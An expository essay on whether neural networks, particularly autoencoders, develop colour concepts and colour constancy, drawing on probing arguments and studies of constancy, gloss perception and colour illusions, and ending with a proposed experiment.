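Reconstruction training discourages a network from sorting colours into categories. Pure red is (1, 0, 0) in RGB, and the colour 10° further round the hue circle is (1, 0.17, 0). To treat both as "red", an autoencoder would have to give them the same code, and its best single output would add a squared error of about 0.007 for each. A network with enough capacity to keep the two colours apart will reduce its error by doing so. A small codebook does force some colours together, and object-recognition networks develop borders between colours. But a smooth ring in a continuous code has no borders, so any that a researcher draws with a probe are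 the researcher's own.

Combination is easier to test. An experimenter could leave all red cubes out of the training pictures and measure how the code changes when a blue ball becomes red. Applying the same change to the code of a blue cube should then produce a red cube. A network with one latent for floor hue and another for object hue, as on 3D Shapes, would have no single "red" to combine with both. The encoders of image generators would probably pass this test, since they store colour block by block and can recolour almost anything. But accurate local copying could be enough to pass, so passing would not show that any part of the network represents the cube and the ball as having the same colour.

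A deflationary reply is that none of this matters, because a concept in a network is just structure that helps people predict and control what the network does. On this view, once researchers can read a colour from the code, change it, and say how far the method generalises, there is nothing left to find out. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* itself declines to give one true meaning of "representation". The deflationary view is clearly right for someone who wants to recolour a car in a picture.

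The word "concept" still creates expectations. Someone who hears that a network has the concept of red will expect it to treat a car as the same red at noon and at dusk. If the latent follows pixel hue, that expectation is false, which matters to anyone using the latent to find red cars. A deflationist can accept this and should want to test whether the expectation holds.

### The same colour under different light

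Colour constancy is the ability to see a surface as roughly the same colour under different lights. In each colour channel, the light that reaches a camera is approximately the surface's reflectance multiplied by the light falling on it. If the dull orange's values are taken as reflectances, a bluish light of (0.5, 0.8, 1) produces (0.402, 0.418, 0.247), an olive with a hue of 66° instead of 30°. Olive paint under white light could produce exactly the same pixels. People can usually tell the two apart by the surroundings, since a white wall beside the orange paint would appear bluish in the image.

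Networks can learn colour constancy when trained with the correct surface colours as labels. Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, rendered objects in a simple room under 279 natural lights and trained networks to identify which of 1,600 Munsell chips matched each object's surface. They then tested the networks under four new lights and scored them on an index that is 1 when the network chooses the right chip and about 0 when it makes no allowance for the light. The table gives median scores for their main network.

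| Scene | Constancy index |
|---|---|
| Normal | 1 |
| Coloured patches removed from the back wall | 0.62 |
| Patches shown as they would look under a different light | 0.22 |
| Whole background shown under a different light | below 0 |

The network was therefore using the surroundings to compensate for the lighting. Copies trained under a single light were 86% accurate under that light, but almost never chose the right chip under the new lights.

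Flachot and colleagues also found that their simplest network arranged surface colours along dimensions like those of human colour vision, while larger networks achieved good constancy without this arrangement. A plain copy of RGB has a colour wheel but no constancy, so finding a colour wheel in a code doesn't show whether the code tracks surface colours or pixel values.

Some of these networks also lose colour constancy under the same conditions as people. *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) compared a network with 20 people who had to pick out a grey lizard from five in virtual reality, under coloured lights. When the researchers recoloured the surroundings to cancel the tint of the light, constancy fell by 74 percentage points for people and 83 for the network. When they held the colour of the surface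 under the lizard constant, it fell by 19 points for people and 17 for the network. The two differed more when extra objects cancelled the tint, with drops of 18 points for people and 51 for the network. This network was also trained on the true surface colours.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, come close to people at the related task of matching materials. In *AppCon-Bench*, Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026) asked people and 12 models which of two objects was made of the same material as a third, with either the lighting or the shape changed. People were right 80% of the time and the best model 77%. That model was slightly better than people when the lighting changed and clearly worse when the shape did. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues note that answers alone cannot show how a model represents material properties internally.

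Constancy can also develop without labels. Ernst, López and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Color Constancy*, rendered 50 cubes that differed only in hue, under coloured spotlights that changed from frame to frame. They trained a network to give similar codes to successive frames of the same cube and dissimilar codes to other frames. The codes formed a hue circle ordered by the true colour of the cubes, and a linear classifier identified the cubes better from these codes than from raw pixels. Unlike the colour wheels in RGB autoencoders, this circle was cleaner than the one in the input. But the training used information about which frames showed the same cube and rewarded the network for ignoring the light, whereas an autoencoder has to keep the effects of the light to rebuild the picture.

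### Could compression produce constancy?

In a simple enough world, it could. Suppose a painted object fills one pixel, and a room whose surfaces never change fills nine. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so in any one colour channel the object's pixel is paint plus light, and each room pixel is light plus a constant. If paint and light vary independently and by the same amount, the first principal component mostly follows the light. The second is

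0.94 × paint − 0.10 × light

One component has a correlation of 0.99 with the paint and only 0.63 with the object's own pixel. A linear VAE with weak compression would therefore give surface colour its own latent, because the light can be inferred from the rest of the room. But if the variance of the light is a tenth of that of the paint, each of the two components mixes paint and light equally. Real rooms also differ from one another, which makes the light harder to separate.

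The closest experiment concerns gloss. A shiny surface can look more or less glossy depending on its shape and lighting, so gloss poses a constancy problem much like colour's. Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021), in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, trained ten networks on 10,000 unlabelled renderings of bumpy surfaces. The networks, all PixelVAEs, compressed each picture into ten latents and learned to predict each pixel from the ones before it.

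A linear probe distinguished glossy from matte surfaces with 99.3% accuracy, although the two were thoroughly mixed in raw pixel space. The probe's gloss values explained 84% of the variance in people's gloss ratings for new images, compared with 73% for the surfaces' actual reflectance. They also predicted many of the cases where people wrongly see a bumpier surface as glossier. Moving a code along the gloss direction made the generated surfaces look more or less glossy to observers.

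This is better evidence than a colour wheel in an RGB autoencoder, because no short formula computes gloss from a pixel. Still, the networks learned by prediction as well as compression, and a simpler autoencoder with 4,096 latents matched people's judgements less well. Gloss was not axis-aligned either, since no single latent predicted it nearly as well as all ten together.

The code also may not represent gloss as people understand it. People see highlights as reflections only when they line up with the shape of the surface, but when Storrs and colleagues shifted the highlights out of place, the networks' predicted gloss did not measurably change. The networks responded to the size, contrast and sharpness of the highlights, which usually go with gloss. In *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026) trained networks on people's gloss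 ratings. Even a network with a single filter predicted those ratings better than the best network trained on physical reflectance. A very simple calculation can therefore produce human-like errors without separating material from light.

Similar effects occur in colour. *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that small networks trained to remove noise or blur show colour illusions, in which a patch's surroundings change the network's output for it. The illusions were about as strong as in people but did not follow the human pattern, and they almost vanished in a network with 17 layers. Restoring damaged pictures is close to an autoencoder's task, but a shift caused by the surroundings counts as colour constancy only if it cancels the effect of the lighting.

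Nobody appears to have tested whether a network trained only to compress develops colour constancy. *Color Constancy Convolutional Autoencoder* (2019) begins with unlabelled reconstruction, but then trains the network to estimate the colour of the light. A proper test would be to train an autoencoder on images of rooms in which paint and light vary independently, fit a probe for paint colour under some lights, and test it under others. It would also apply the same probe to raw pixels and to an untrained network, and repeat Flachot and colleagues' test with the wrong background. The code for orange paint in bluish light should be close to the code for orange paint in white light if the network encodes surface colour, but close to the code for olive if it encodes pixel colour.
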